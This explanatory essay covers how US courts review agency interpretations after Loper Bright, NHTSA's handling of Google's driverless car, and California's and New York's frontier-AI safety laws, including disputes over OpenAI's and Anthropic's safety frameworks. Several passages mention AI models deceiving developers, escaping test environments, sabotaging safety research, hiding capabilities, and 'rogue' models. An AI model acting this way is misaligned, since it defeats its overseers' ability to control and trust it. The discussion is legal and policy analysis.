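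In *Rutherford v. United States* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the Sentencing Commission had exceeded its statutory authority. Justice Barrett, writing for the majority, first interpreted "extraordinary and compelling" and then found that the Commission's policy conflicted with that meaning. She wrote that the Commission must stay "within the statutory goalposts, no matter how wide they might be", as quoted in the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Loper Bright Surfaces in the Supreme Court’s Opinion in Rutherford* (2026). Justice Sotomayor, in dissent, thought the only question was whether the Commission had acted unreasonably.

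*Rutherford* may not apply widely, because Congress had deliberately refused to help people already serving these sentences and the Commission's policy conflicted with that decision. Few agencies defining "frontier model" would face such a specific obstacle. But drafters have reason to worry about the order in which Barrett took the questions. If a judge settles what a term means before looking at the agency's definition, an express power to define the term protects the agency less than it seems to, as the FCC had already found with mobile broadband.

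### Major questions

Under the major questions doctrine, courts also expect Congress to speak clearly before they accept that it gave an agency power over a matter of great economic and political significance. Roberts repeated in *Loper Bright* that Congress rarely grants extraordinary powers through "vague terms". Kagan named three earlier cases, on workplace health, climate change and student loans, in which she thought the Court had replaced an agency's judgment with its own.

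The major questions doctrine limits the flexibility that Roberts said words like "appropriate" can give agencies. The word can leave an agency free to choose how it regulates power plants, yet be too vague to let it restructure the electricity industry. The Federal Trade Commission could probably still use its old power over "unfair or deceptive" practices against false advertising of a chatbot. If it used the same words to require a license for training large models, it would almost certainly face a major questions challenge. Because the doctrine depends on economic and political importance, AI rules may also become more vulnerable to it as the industry grows, even if neither the statute nor the rule changes.

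The major questions doctrine's support on the Court is less clear than it was. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (February 2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an emergency statute that lets the president "regulate" imports does not let him impose tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts relied partly on the doctrine, but only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined those parts of his opinion, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026). A president or agency can evidently lose a major case without a majority agreeing on the doctrine.

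### Old rules and new challengers

Three days after *Loper Bright*, the Court made old regulations easier to challenge in *Corner Post v. Board of Governors*. People who challenge a federal rule under the Administrative Procedure Act have six years to sue, and the Court held that this period begins when the rule first harms the challenger, as the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *After Supreme Court Victory Opens Courthouse Doors, Corner Post Prevails on Remand* (2025) explains. Corner Post, a truck stop and convenience store in North Dakota, could therefore sue in 2021 over a 2011 Federal Reserve rule that capped the fees banks collect on debit card purchases.

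It then won in August 2025, when a district court held that the Federal Reserve had counted a category of costs that Congress had not allowed, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *ND District Court Invalidates Longstanding Debit Card Interchange Rule* (2025). The judge struck down the rule but kept it in force during the appeal. The Eighth Circuit affirmed the decision in the fall of 2026, the ABA Banking Journal reported. By then the rule was fifteen years old. The statute called for fees that were "reasonable and proportional" to a bank's costs, according to Courthouse News. "Reasonable" is one of Roberts's examples of a flexible word, but the rule was still struck down because the dispute was about which costs the Federal Reserve could count.

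The AI industry would keep producing new companies that could bring challenges. A startup founded in 2035 could challenge a 2027 rule that every existing company had accepted, and investors might set up a company partly for that purpose. The rule would never be entirely safe from challenge, however well the industry had adapted to it.

Companies can also contest an agency's reading without suing the agency, by waiting until somebody tries to enforce a rule against them and then arguing that the agency misread the statute. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), a case about advertising faxes, Justice Kavanaugh wrote, in a passage quoted by National Review, that a district court in an enforcement case must decide for itself whether the agency's interpretation is correct. District courts may reach different answers, and companies would then face conflicting interpretations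 until a higher court settled the question.

### How agencies have fared since 2024

Courts took up *Loper Bright* quickly. Craig (2025), in *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, counted more than 400 citations to the decision in its first six months. Courts had cited *Chevron* about 450 times a year on average.

*Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026) has the most detailed figures on outcomes. The study, written for the Center for Progressive Reform, which advocates stronger regulation, covers 91 lower-court cases from the first 14 months after the ruling. Agencies won 52 of them (57%), meaning that the court agreed with the agency's reading of the statute, although a few of the rules later fell for other reasons.

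| How the court resolved the question | Cases | Agency wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier ruling under *Chevron* already settled it | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| The court found the text unambiguous | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| The court found that Congress had given the agency discretion | 18 | 16 | 89% |
| The court chose the best reading itself | 49 | 27 | 55% |
| All cases | 91 | 52 | 57% |

The difference between the 89% and 55% win rates suggests that when courts find a delegation, they defer to agencies much as they did under *Chevron*. This deference is less common than it was under *Chevron*, though, since courts found a delegation in only about a fifth of the cases. They declined to find one in terms such as "offense" and "crime of child abuse". The win rates also can't show that delegation causes agencies to win, because a judge who already agrees with an agency may be readier to find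 that Congress gave it discretion, much as judges under *Chevron* may have found ambiguity when it suited them.

*Skidmore* weight seems to have made little difference. Judges considered the *Skidmore* factors in 15 of the 49 cases in which the court chose the best reading itself, and agencies won 8 of those 15. A few courts used the factors against the agency, for example because it had departed from its earlier practice.

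Goodwin and Holm compare their 57% with the 77.4% that Barnett and Walker found when appeals courts applied *Chevron*. That overstates the fall, because the 77.4% excludes cases in which those courts did not apply the doctrine. Barnett and Walker's overall figure of 71% is a fairer baseline. If the 91 cases were a random sample, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain a 14-point drop. But Barnett and Walker's cases ended in 2013 and came only from appeals courts. Some of the decline may have happened before *Loper Bright*, and some may reflect the different mix of courts and disputes.

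Government lawyers have described a smaller change. A Justice Department official quoted by Thomson Reuters said that agencies' win rates had been "pretty consistent, at least so far". Lucero (2026) reports in *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says* that another of the department's lawyers said in January 2026 that appeals courts had mostly upheld agencies. A 57% win rate would fit that description, and the department defends agencies in court, so it has some reason to play down their losses. Supporters of the ruling accept that agencies now lose more often and welcome it. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026) argues that agencies had exceeded the authority Congress gave them, and that the decision was supposed to lower their win rate.

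These figures leave out rules that agencies decided not to write. Environmental Protection Agency head Lee Zeldin has cited the duty to follow a statute's best reading as a reason not to claim broader powers, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *EPA Administrator Zeldin Discusses Governing by Loper Bright’s “Single Best Reading”* (2026). It is hard to tell how much of this restraint *Loper Bright* caused, because an administration that wants less regulation would welcome the argument anyway. If agencies generally became more cautious, their win rate in court could recover even as they regulated less.

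### Does the ruling slow AI regulation?

Bullock, writing for the Institute for Law & AI before the decision, expected the end of *Chevron* to produce "fewer and less aggressive regulations". He thought AI would suffer more than most fields because it depends more on agencies' expertise and on their ability to respond faster than Congress. He was especially concerned about old statutes. The Federal Trade Commission's power over "unfair or deceptive" practices, for example, dates from 1938, and any attempt to apply such language to AI will run into gaps that *Chevron* had let agencies fill.

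Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, took a different view in Hyperdimensional's *What Overruling Chevron Means for AI*, published a few days after the ruling. Ball thought the Court was right, because courts should resolve statutory ambiguities even when they are highly technical, and deference had let unaccountable agencies grow. He expected the effects to be slow and perhaps smaller than forecast. The Supreme Court had not deferred to an agency under *Chevron* since 2016, and past decisions would stand. The ruling has little bearing on state AI laws, because it concerns federal agencies and federal statutes.

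*Chevron* had faded at the Supreme Court before *Loper Bright*, but Kagan pointed out that the D.C. Circuit, which reviews a large share of agency interpretations, was still using it in 2023. This mattered because most disputes over agency rules end in the lower courts. Ball himself had doubts about how well judges would do the job. He wrote that the Supreme Court had repeatedly avoided clear rulings on the internet and that AI could be much harder.

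Loper Bright affects how often agencies reverse themselves, how far they can update an interpretation, and how exposed they are to lawsuits. These effects differ in size, and much of the disagreement about the ruling comes from treating them as a single change.

Reversals should become rarer, because once a court has found the best reading, a new administration cannot replace it. Roberts thought this was badly needed, and wrote that *Chevron* had left people in "an eternal fog of uncertainty". But *Regulatory Settlement, Stare Decisis, and Loper Bright* (Bressman and Stack, 2025) examined two decades of regulations that the D.C. Circuit had upheld under *Chevron* and found that agencies seldom reversed their readings. Broadband seems to have been an unusual case. The study suggests that the gain in stability is modest, though it covers one court and only readings that survived a challenge,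 so it may miss reversals elsewhere.

Agencies have lost more of their ability to update their interpretations. Suppose Congress had required testing of "dangerous models" without saying what that meant. Under *Chevron*, the agency could have revised its reading whenever models changed, as long as the new reading was reasonable. Now a court's answer would hold until Congress amended the statute. If Congress had instead told the agency to define the term, the agency could still revise the definition as models changed, but it could also reverse it after every presidential election. The same legal power allows both kinds of change, so Congress cannot easily grant one without the other.

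The ruling is more likely to cause delay after a rule is issued than before. Companies have better odds in court, new ones can sue over old rules, and defendants can raise the same objections in enforcement cases. The ruling does not itself make issuing a rule slower. Agencies were not quick under *Chevron* either, and the FCC took 18 months over cable broadband when the doctrine was at its height. But an agency that expects more legal challenges will probably spend longer building its record, and a developer that doubts a rule will survive may put off complying.

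Agencies can avoid some of this risk by not making rules at all. Ball, citing the policy analyst Adam Thierer, warned that they might turn to guidance and informal pressure. His example was President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required companies to report to the Commerce Department when they trained models using more than 10^26 operations. Ball thought the reporting was lawful, but he worried about the conversations that might follow. An official could say they disliked a safety practice, or suggest holding back a model until after an election, and only the company would be able to sue.

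*Loper Bright* probably makes agencies more tempted to issue guidance instead of formal rules. Under *Mead*, informal guidance rarely earned *Chevron* deference, so agencies had a reason to use formal procedures. Now a formal rule gets no more deference than guidance does, unless Congress has delegated discretion to the agency. An agency still needs a formal rule to bind an unwilling company, but it has less reason to go through the procedure if it only wants cooperation.

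## Automated vehicles and the meaning of driver

American car makers have relied on informal guidance for decades. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets the federal safety standards for new vehicles, and anyone unsure what a standard means can write and ask. The public can search 16,517 interpretations in NHTSA's *Interpretation Files Search*. In 1987, for example, an Italian technical institute asked about a headlamp that could also serve as a fog lamp, and NHTSA answered 126 days later.

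On November 12, 2015, Google asked in the same way about a car with no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA replied 84 days later, on February 4, 2016. It answered part of the question by reinterpreting the word "driver". The rest needed formal changes to the standards, most of which NHTSA has not finished eleven years after Google asked.

### Google's three readings

Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet NHTSA's standards. NHTSA tests some of those vehicles but does not approve cars before they go on sale. Google therefore had to know how the standards applied to its car before certifying it. The regulations defined the driver as the occupant who sits "immediately behind the steering control system", but nobody in Google's car could steer. Many standards also required a device to be where the driver could see or reach it. Google thought that giving passengers controls might be dangerous,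 because passengers could override the driving system.

Google suggested three ways NHTSA could interpret "driver" for this car. NHTSA could treat the word as meaningless and ignore the provisions that used it, treat the driving system as the driver, or treat whoever sat in the left front seat as the driver, even though that person could not drive the car. NHTSA (2016) chose the driving system, reasoning that if no occupant can drive the car, the driver is "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving".

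This reading helped Google less than it seemed to. Because the driving system counted as the driver, the provisions that mention a driver still applied, whereas they would not have if "driver" had meant nothing. Google therefore had to show that a computer met them. Transportation Secretary Anthony Foxx called the interpretation significant but said manufacturers still had to prove their vehicles met the standards, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Rules Key to Driverless Car Future* (2016).

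### Where the text gave way

NHTSA settled some points by custom. One standard requires a tire information placard on the "driver's side" pillar. In America the driver's side has always meant the left, so Google could put the placard there. Another standard requires a seat for the driver, which a computer doesn't need. The brake standard lets manufacturers either warn the driver about worn linings or provide a way to inspect them, so Google could choose inspection and avoid the question of who the driver was.

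On many other provisions, NHTSA agreed that the driving system was the driver but would not accept that the car complied. For example, the driver must be able to operate certain controls and see certain warning lights. NHTSA accepted that the system could "operate" and "see" them electronically, but had no test for either, so it could not have checked Google's certification. For rear visibility, Google proposed accepting sensor data at least equivalent to the view in the mirrors and backup camera. NHTSA replied that it would first have to develop criteria for whether a computer had as much information about the area behind the car as a human driver would.

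Other provisions left no room for interpretation. The brake standard required that the main brakes "shall be activated by means of a foot control". Google argued that its system would stop the car safely and pass every performance test, but NHTSA answered that the system had no feet or hands, so the design did not comply with the text. The headlamp switch had to respond to the "driver's hand or foot", which also ruled out Google's design.

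NHTSA applied this limit strictly to turn signals. The standard required them to cancel themselves when the steering wheel turns back, and required that the driver also be able to cancel them by hand. NHTSA agreed that Google's automatic cancellation worked "as NHTSA would have intended, had vehicles without steering wheels been available". It still refused, because the system had no "manually operated control". By contrast, the theft-protection standard requires only that the brake "be depressed" before the car shifts out of park. NHTSA thought something other than a human foot could do that, but it wanted to know more about how Google's system would.

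The two provisions differ mainly in their wording. A requirement that refers to a foot doesn't work when no human is driving, but one that describes a function can apply to a machine if somebody can test it. NHTSA explained that an interpretation can clarify a term but cannot change the clear language of a regulation, even if the change would be good policy. To change that language, the agency would have to amend the regulation through rulemaking, which means publishing a proposal and considering public comments. Until then, Google could apply for an exemption.

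| Requirement | NHTSA's answer in February 2016 | Formal change by late 2026 | Time since Google's question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tire placard on the "driver's side" | Put it on the left | Proposed April 2026 | 10 years 4 months |
| Windshield wipers, positioned by reference to the driver's seat | Google cannot certify this as written | Proposed March 2026 | 10 years 4 months |
| Foot-operated brakes | The text rules the design out | Proposed June 2026 | 10 years 7 months |
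| Headlamp switch for hand or foot | The text rules the design out | Proposed October 2026 | 10 years 11 months |
| Rear view for the driver | The system is the driver, but no test exists | On the July 2026 agenda | More than 10 years |
| Stability tests based on steering-wheel angle | Google cannot certify without a wheel | On the July 2026 agenda | More than 10 years |

The times in the table run to the date of the proposal, not to a final rule. NHTSA took about 46 times as long to propose a brake rule as to answer Google's letter.

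### Exemptions and their limits

To get an exemption, a manufacturer has to show that its vehicle is as safe as one that meets the standard. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Advances AV Framework* gives the limit as 2,500 exempt vehicles a year for each manufacturer, which is enough for a taxi service in a few cities but not for mass production.

Even an exemption has been hard to get. According to 环球网's *美国拟取消无人车刹车踏板强制配置，颠覆造车逻辑* (2026), a Chinese news report based on a Reuters story, reviews have been slow, and General Motors applied several times without success. NHTSA announced a streamlined procedure in June 2025, and in 2026 it asked for comments on interim guidance for commercial exemptions. It also runs an exemption program for research and demonstrations, but vehicles exempted under that program cannot be sold or leased. Sidley's *The Department of Transportation's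 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026) notes that NHTSA has recently begun granting these research and demonstration exemptions to American companies.

### Rewriting the standards

NHTSA began the formal work two years after its letter. Its *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) lists the steps. In February 2018, the agency asked the public which standards hindered vehicles without manual controls or with unusual seating. In May 2019, it published an advance notice on how to test vehicles without manual controls, which invited comments before the agency drafted a rule. It then separated out the standards that protect people inside the car during a crash, proposed changes to them on March 30, 2020, and published the final rule exactly two years later.

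The 2022 rule took effect on September 26 of that year, according to the Government Accountability Office's notice to Congress, *Occupant Protection for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2022). That was four years and seven months after the first request for comments, and six years and ten months after Google's letter. The rule updated 13 crash-protection standards and exempted cargo-only vehicles from rules designed to protect occupants. A car with controls that fold away must meet the standards both with the controls in place and with them folded away, as Hogan Lovells' *NHTSA issues occupant protection safety standards for automated driving system equipped vehicles* explains. NHTSA also defined "manually operated driving controls", which let later proposals refer to vehicles without such controls and avoid the question of who was driving.

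The rule did not cover brakes, lights or mirrors. A single large rulemaking on standards for such equipment had been on NHTSA's agenda since 2018, according to the National Law Review, which suggested that smaller, separate rules might move faster. In September 2025, NHTSA announced three smaller rulemakings, covering gear displays, wipers and defrosters, and lights. By July 2026, its agenda listed eight rulemakings covering ten standards. NHTSA had published proposals for five of them by late October, when it proposed the lighting changes, but none appears to have become final. The lighting proposal was open for comment until November 25, 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Revives Rules for Car Bulb Size Reporting*.

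Through rulemaking, the brake proposal would add requirements that NHTSA could not have created in 2016 with a letter reinterpreting "foot control". It would drop the foot pedal requirement for cars without manual controls but keep the required stopping distances. Testers normally start measuring when a foot presses the pedal. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that they would instead start when the driving system transmits its electronic command. Passengers in every seat would have to be able to see the brake warning light, since there is no driver's seat. The brakes would also have to respond to a system on board, so a company could not rely on remote commands alone.

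Public consultation accounts for little of the delay. After more than ten years without a proposal, NHTSA allowed about 30 days for comments on the brake proposal and then added another 30. Some of the delay came from research into how to test cars that nobody drives. NHTSA has published the first two volumes of that research, which cover 30 standards. Political priorities probably explain much of the rest. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports that on June 3, 2026, the agency published 14 final rules removing obsolete text from its standards. Deleting old text is easier than designing a test, but an agency able to publish 14 rules in one day could presumably have dealt with the tire placard before 2026.

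These changes adapt existing equipment rules to cars with no human driver, but they don't test how well the software drives. Sidley reports that standards for driving performance are still at an early stage, with no proposal imminent, and may not be finished under the current administration. NHTSA can investigate unsafe behavior as a defect and oversee recalls, but it has no equivalent of a driving test for software, which it accepted as a driver more than a decade ago.

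### Auer, Kisor and Perez

In its letter, NHTSA was interpreting its own regulations, so *Loper Bright*, which concerned statutes, does not directly apply. Courts use a separate doctrine named after *Auer v. Robbins* (1997), a case about overtime pay for St. Louis police officers. The Supreme Court accepted the Labor Department's reading of its own regulation, even though the department had offered it in a legal brief, because the reading was not "plainly erroneous or inconsistent with the regulation". Defenders of the doctrine usually argue that the agency wrote the text and knows what it was trying to achieve. Critics reply that the doctrine rewards agencies for writing vague rules and deciding later what they mean.

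In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), a case about a Vietnam veteran's disability benefits, the Court kept *Auer* by five votes to four but restricted it. A judge must first use all the ordinary tools of interpretation and may defer only if the regulation is still genuinely ambiguous. The agency's reading must also be reasonable, represent its official position, draw on its expertise and reflect its considered judgment. A judge may not defer to a reading invented for a lawsuit or to a new one that unfairly surprises the people it affects.

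NHTSA's letter would probably meet most of these conditions. Its chief counsel signed it, the subject was technical, and Google could not easily claim surprise because it had requested the answer. The ambiguity condition is harder to meet, because the regulation defines a driver as an "occupant" and NHTSA itself described the driving system as a piece of equipment. A judge could reasonably decide that a car without a human driver has no "driver" at all. NHTSA read the word "foot" strictly but "occupant" much more loosely, which suggests that it had stretched the definition to its limit, and perhaps too far. It seems to have recognized this weakness, since it said it would consider amending the definition.

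*Kisor* appears to remain good law in late 2026, but it is more vulnerable than it was in 2019. Justice Gorsuch argued then that the Administrative Procedure Act requires judges to decide for themselves what agency regulations mean. Chief Justice Roberts cast the deciding vote to keep *Auer*, largely out of respect for precedent, but five years later he relied on the same section of the act to overrule *Chevron*. An agency planning to update its rules through letters should probably not count on courts continuing to defer.

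The procedure for changing an interpretation is better established. In 2006, the Labor Department said that typical mortgage loan officers were not entitled to overtime, but it reversed that position in 2010 without asking for comments. The D.C. Circuit required agencies to use notice and comment before significantly changing a settled interpretation of a regulation. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015). The Administrative Procedure Act lets agencies issue interpretive statements without notice and comment, so the Court held that agencies can also change them without it. These statements do not have the force of law, and a court can still reject a change that the agency fails to justify.

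NHTSA can therefore change its interpretation of a standard as quickly as it can write a letter, without amending the standard. For example, it had previously interpreted the standard on hazard lights as forbidding a car to flash them automatically. In 2016 it said that a self-driving system could flash them without conflicting with the standard, because if the system is the driver, then the driver turns on the lights. This flexibility is useful when technology changes, but it gives little certainty to a company that has to design a car years in advance. NHTSA warned Google that new facts could lead it to change or withdraw its answers.

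### Who gets to ask

Letters give the company that asks an advantage. Google chose which provisions to raise, described its own design and suggested the answers. It also sent NHTSA more information about turn signals in January 2016. NHTSA did not invite comments from rival manufacturers, insurers or pedestrians before it replied. The public could read the answer only after NHTSA had sent it, and Consumer Watchdog notes that news reports first appeared on February 10. Anyone who disagreed would have struggled to challenge the letter in court, because it did not approve any vehicle. NHTSA also limited its answers to Google's design, so a competitor with a different design could learn from the letter but not rely on it.

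Still, Google did not get most of what it wanted. NHTSA refused to waive the requirements for foot brakes, hand-operated switches and driver warnings, and it told Google in several places to reconsider its assumption that passengers would never need controls. NHTSA explained its decision on each provision and posted the explanations on its website within days, according to Insurance Journal's *Software Qualifies as a Driver, Says U.S. Safety Agency* (2016). Rival companies and safety groups could see which rules blocked Google's design and which ones NHTSA thought it might need to change.

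Public procedures can favor particular companies too. Carter (2026) pointed out in *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes* that the October lighting proposal suits Tesla's car without a steering wheel, although Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, also has such a vehicle and would benefit as well. Industry also helped defeat a program NHTSA proposed in January 2025, under which companies would have disclosed safety information in return for possible exemptions. Crowell & Moring reports that trade groups objected to the paperwork, while the National Safety Council wanted the program to be mandatory. NHTSA withdrew it in June 2026 because it expected few companies to join. Safety advocates could comment on the program, but companies could decide the outcome by refusing to take part.

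The case for letters is strongest on points like the tire placard, where the answer hardly affects safety and a ten-year wait helps nobody. It is weaker on the meaning of "driver", because that interpretation affected dozens of provisions at once and came close to rewriting a definition. NHTSA could have published Google's question and taken comments for 30 days before answering. Even with the full 30 days added, Google would have had its reply in 114 days.

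## California, New York and the FTC: enforcing safety rules that companies write

NHTSA wrote the standards that Google asked about, and it decided what they meant. California's AI safety law gives both jobs to the companies. Since January 2026, the largest AI developers have had to write their own safety rules, publish them and follow them. Each developer therefore interprets rules that it wrote and can change, and the state intervenes only if it thinks the developer has broken them. New York will adopt much the same system in January 2027.

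### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, on September 29, 2025. *California's SB 53*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, describes the act as the first state law aimed specifically at frontier AI.

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties fall on large frontier developers, which are those with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and what it will do about that risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain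 kinds, such as a biological weapon attack. The law lets each company choose its own thresholds and safeguards. A company can change its framework at any time, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition of an incident leaves much to the developer's judgment. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model escapes from a test environment and hurts nobody, the escape would probably count only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it, and it showed "materially increased catastrophic risk".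 A developer that decides the increase was not material doesn't report the event, and the state may never learn of it unless an employee speaks up. The law protects certain employees who do.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, of up to $1 million per violation. A large developer can be liable if it fails to publish a required document, report an incident, or follow its own framework, or if it makes a materially misleading statement about its compliance. No agency has a general power to define the law's terms, and the law has no counterpart to NHTSA's letters, so a developer that is unsure what its duties mean cannot get an authoritative answer in advance.

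California planned for some of its definitions to go out of date. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine which companies and models fall under the law. The legislature has to pass a bill to change any of them. The department does not have to consider whether "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incident" still describes the right dangers, although those terms seem more likely to need revision when models acquire new abilities.

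### New York's rulemaking office

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts her objection that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She had agreed on amendments with the legislature before signing. A senator introduced them on January 8, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki, and Hochul signed them on March 27, 78 days later. A legislature can evidently clarify a law faster than NHTSA answered Google, at least when the governor has already made a deal with its leaders.

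The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It requires the same frameworks and uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's law (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). The main difference is a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which has broad power to make rules and enforce the act.

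| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Who writes the safety framework | The company | The company |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who can make rules under the law | Office of Emergency Services, on accepting federal reporting standards instead | The new office, broadly |
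| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general and the new office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The New York office may be able to state in a regulation how it interprets a vague term and revise that interpretation as models change, which no California agency can do. A regulation would still have to stay within the statute, and New York's courts would decide how much weight to give it under state law. The two states could also interpret their shared definition differently. Most developers would then probably follow the stricter interpretation everywhere, which would give the New York office considerable influence over companies based in California.

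The federal government has tried to overturn state AI laws. On December 11, 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later. A president can't repeal a state statute, so the order can affect the California and New York laws only through judges, federal agencies or Congress. None of them appears to have displaced either law by early December 2026.

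### OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over SB 53 began within six weeks of the law taking effect. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates models by how dangerous their capabilities are, and chief executive Sam Altman said GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to reach "high" for cybersecurity. Under the framework, OpenAI will not release a model with that rating until it has put safeguards in place (Fortune, 2026).

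OpenAI had adopted safeguards against misuse by customers, such as monitoring and restricted access to the most sensitive capabilities. The framework also calls for safeguards against misalignment, in case the model deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing the model without the misalignment safeguards.

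Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, described both readings of OpenAI's framework. The Midas Project thought a high cybersecurity rating alone triggered the misalignment safeguards. OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only when a high rating came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said this model lacked that ability. OpenAI had included the autonomy condition in the safety report it published with the model. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said the report had clarified what the company meant.

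OpenAI's reading has a sensible basis. A model that can't pursue a plan for long has fewer chances to sabotage anything, so the safeguards might achieve little. But the company needed a second document to supply the condition, and that document appeared just when the condition became useful. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that even if the text was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. SB 53 would have allowed that, provided OpenAI published the change and its reasons.

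OpenAI also handled factual uncertainty in two different ways. It wrote in its safety report that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the high threshold for cybersecurity, but was treating the model as if it did. On autonomy, OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test and relied on proxies and its own staff's judgment, and it resolved the doubt in favor of fewer safeguards. The Midas Project objected that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work.

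SB 53 excuses a misleading statement about compliance if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. That defense doesn't cover a failure to follow the framework, so OpenAI could sincerely believe its reading and still lose if a judge preferred the Midas Project's. The statute doesn't specify how a judge should interpret a company's framework. In contract law, courts often resolve ambiguity against whoever drafted the text. Under *Kisor*, they sometimes do the opposite for federal agencies and defer to an agency's reading of its own ambiguous rules. The contract approach seems to fit better here, because a company has a stronger financial reason than an agency to write vague rules and decide later what they mean.

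No judge seems likely to decide the point soon. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and it does not appear to have announced any action since. In July 2026, after reports of rogue OpenAI models, some experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the misalignment safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). In the meantime, OpenAI has followed its own reading, which no official has endorsed.

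Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. He said you can "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice". The law may even discourage ambitious plans, since each commitment a company adds is another it could violate.

### Anthropic's threshold for accelerating progress

Anthropic has a different difficulty with its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sets a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, but people disagree about whether the company has reached it, and Anthropic has repeatedly had to explain what the threshold means.

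| Date | Anthropic's wording or reading |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | It has "observed or projected" growth in effective training compute, over one year, equal to two average years between 2018 and 2024 |
| February 24, 2026 | AI compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2, 2026 | The doubling refers to AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity |
| July 8, 2026 | AI's help does not count as crossing the threshold if overall progress is steady or slowing |
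| November 10, 2026 | Anthropic has met the threshold, judging by the models it expects |

*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* preserves the 2024 wording. The current text, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is for models to become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" capabilities improving at double the usual rate. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

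Double the rate means two years of ordinary progress in one. Suppose more hardware and better algorithms each normally triple a model's effective computing power in a year, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, the gain would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. The policy compares the current pace with two baselines, the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without that help. If progress would have slowed to half that fastest pace but AI kept it from slowing, the current pace would be double the first baseline but only equal to the second, so the threshold would not be met.

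The April clarification chose a reading that put the threshold several times higher than the alternative, although Anthropic (2026) said the clarification did not significantly change the policy. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, estimated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that AI would have to speed up researchers' work about four- to ninefold to double overall progress, because progress also depends on hardware and on computing power for experiments. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelvefold by late 2026. If that is even roughly right, the company would have passed a threshold based on productivity long before one based on capabilities. Anthropic's choice was still reasonable, since the 2024 version had also measured the growth of AI systems.

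In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that it had not met the threshold, though it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, as SiliconANGLE reported. In the public version, the company put the acceleration below a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it added in the private version that it was "plausible we do exceed this factor", though it thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

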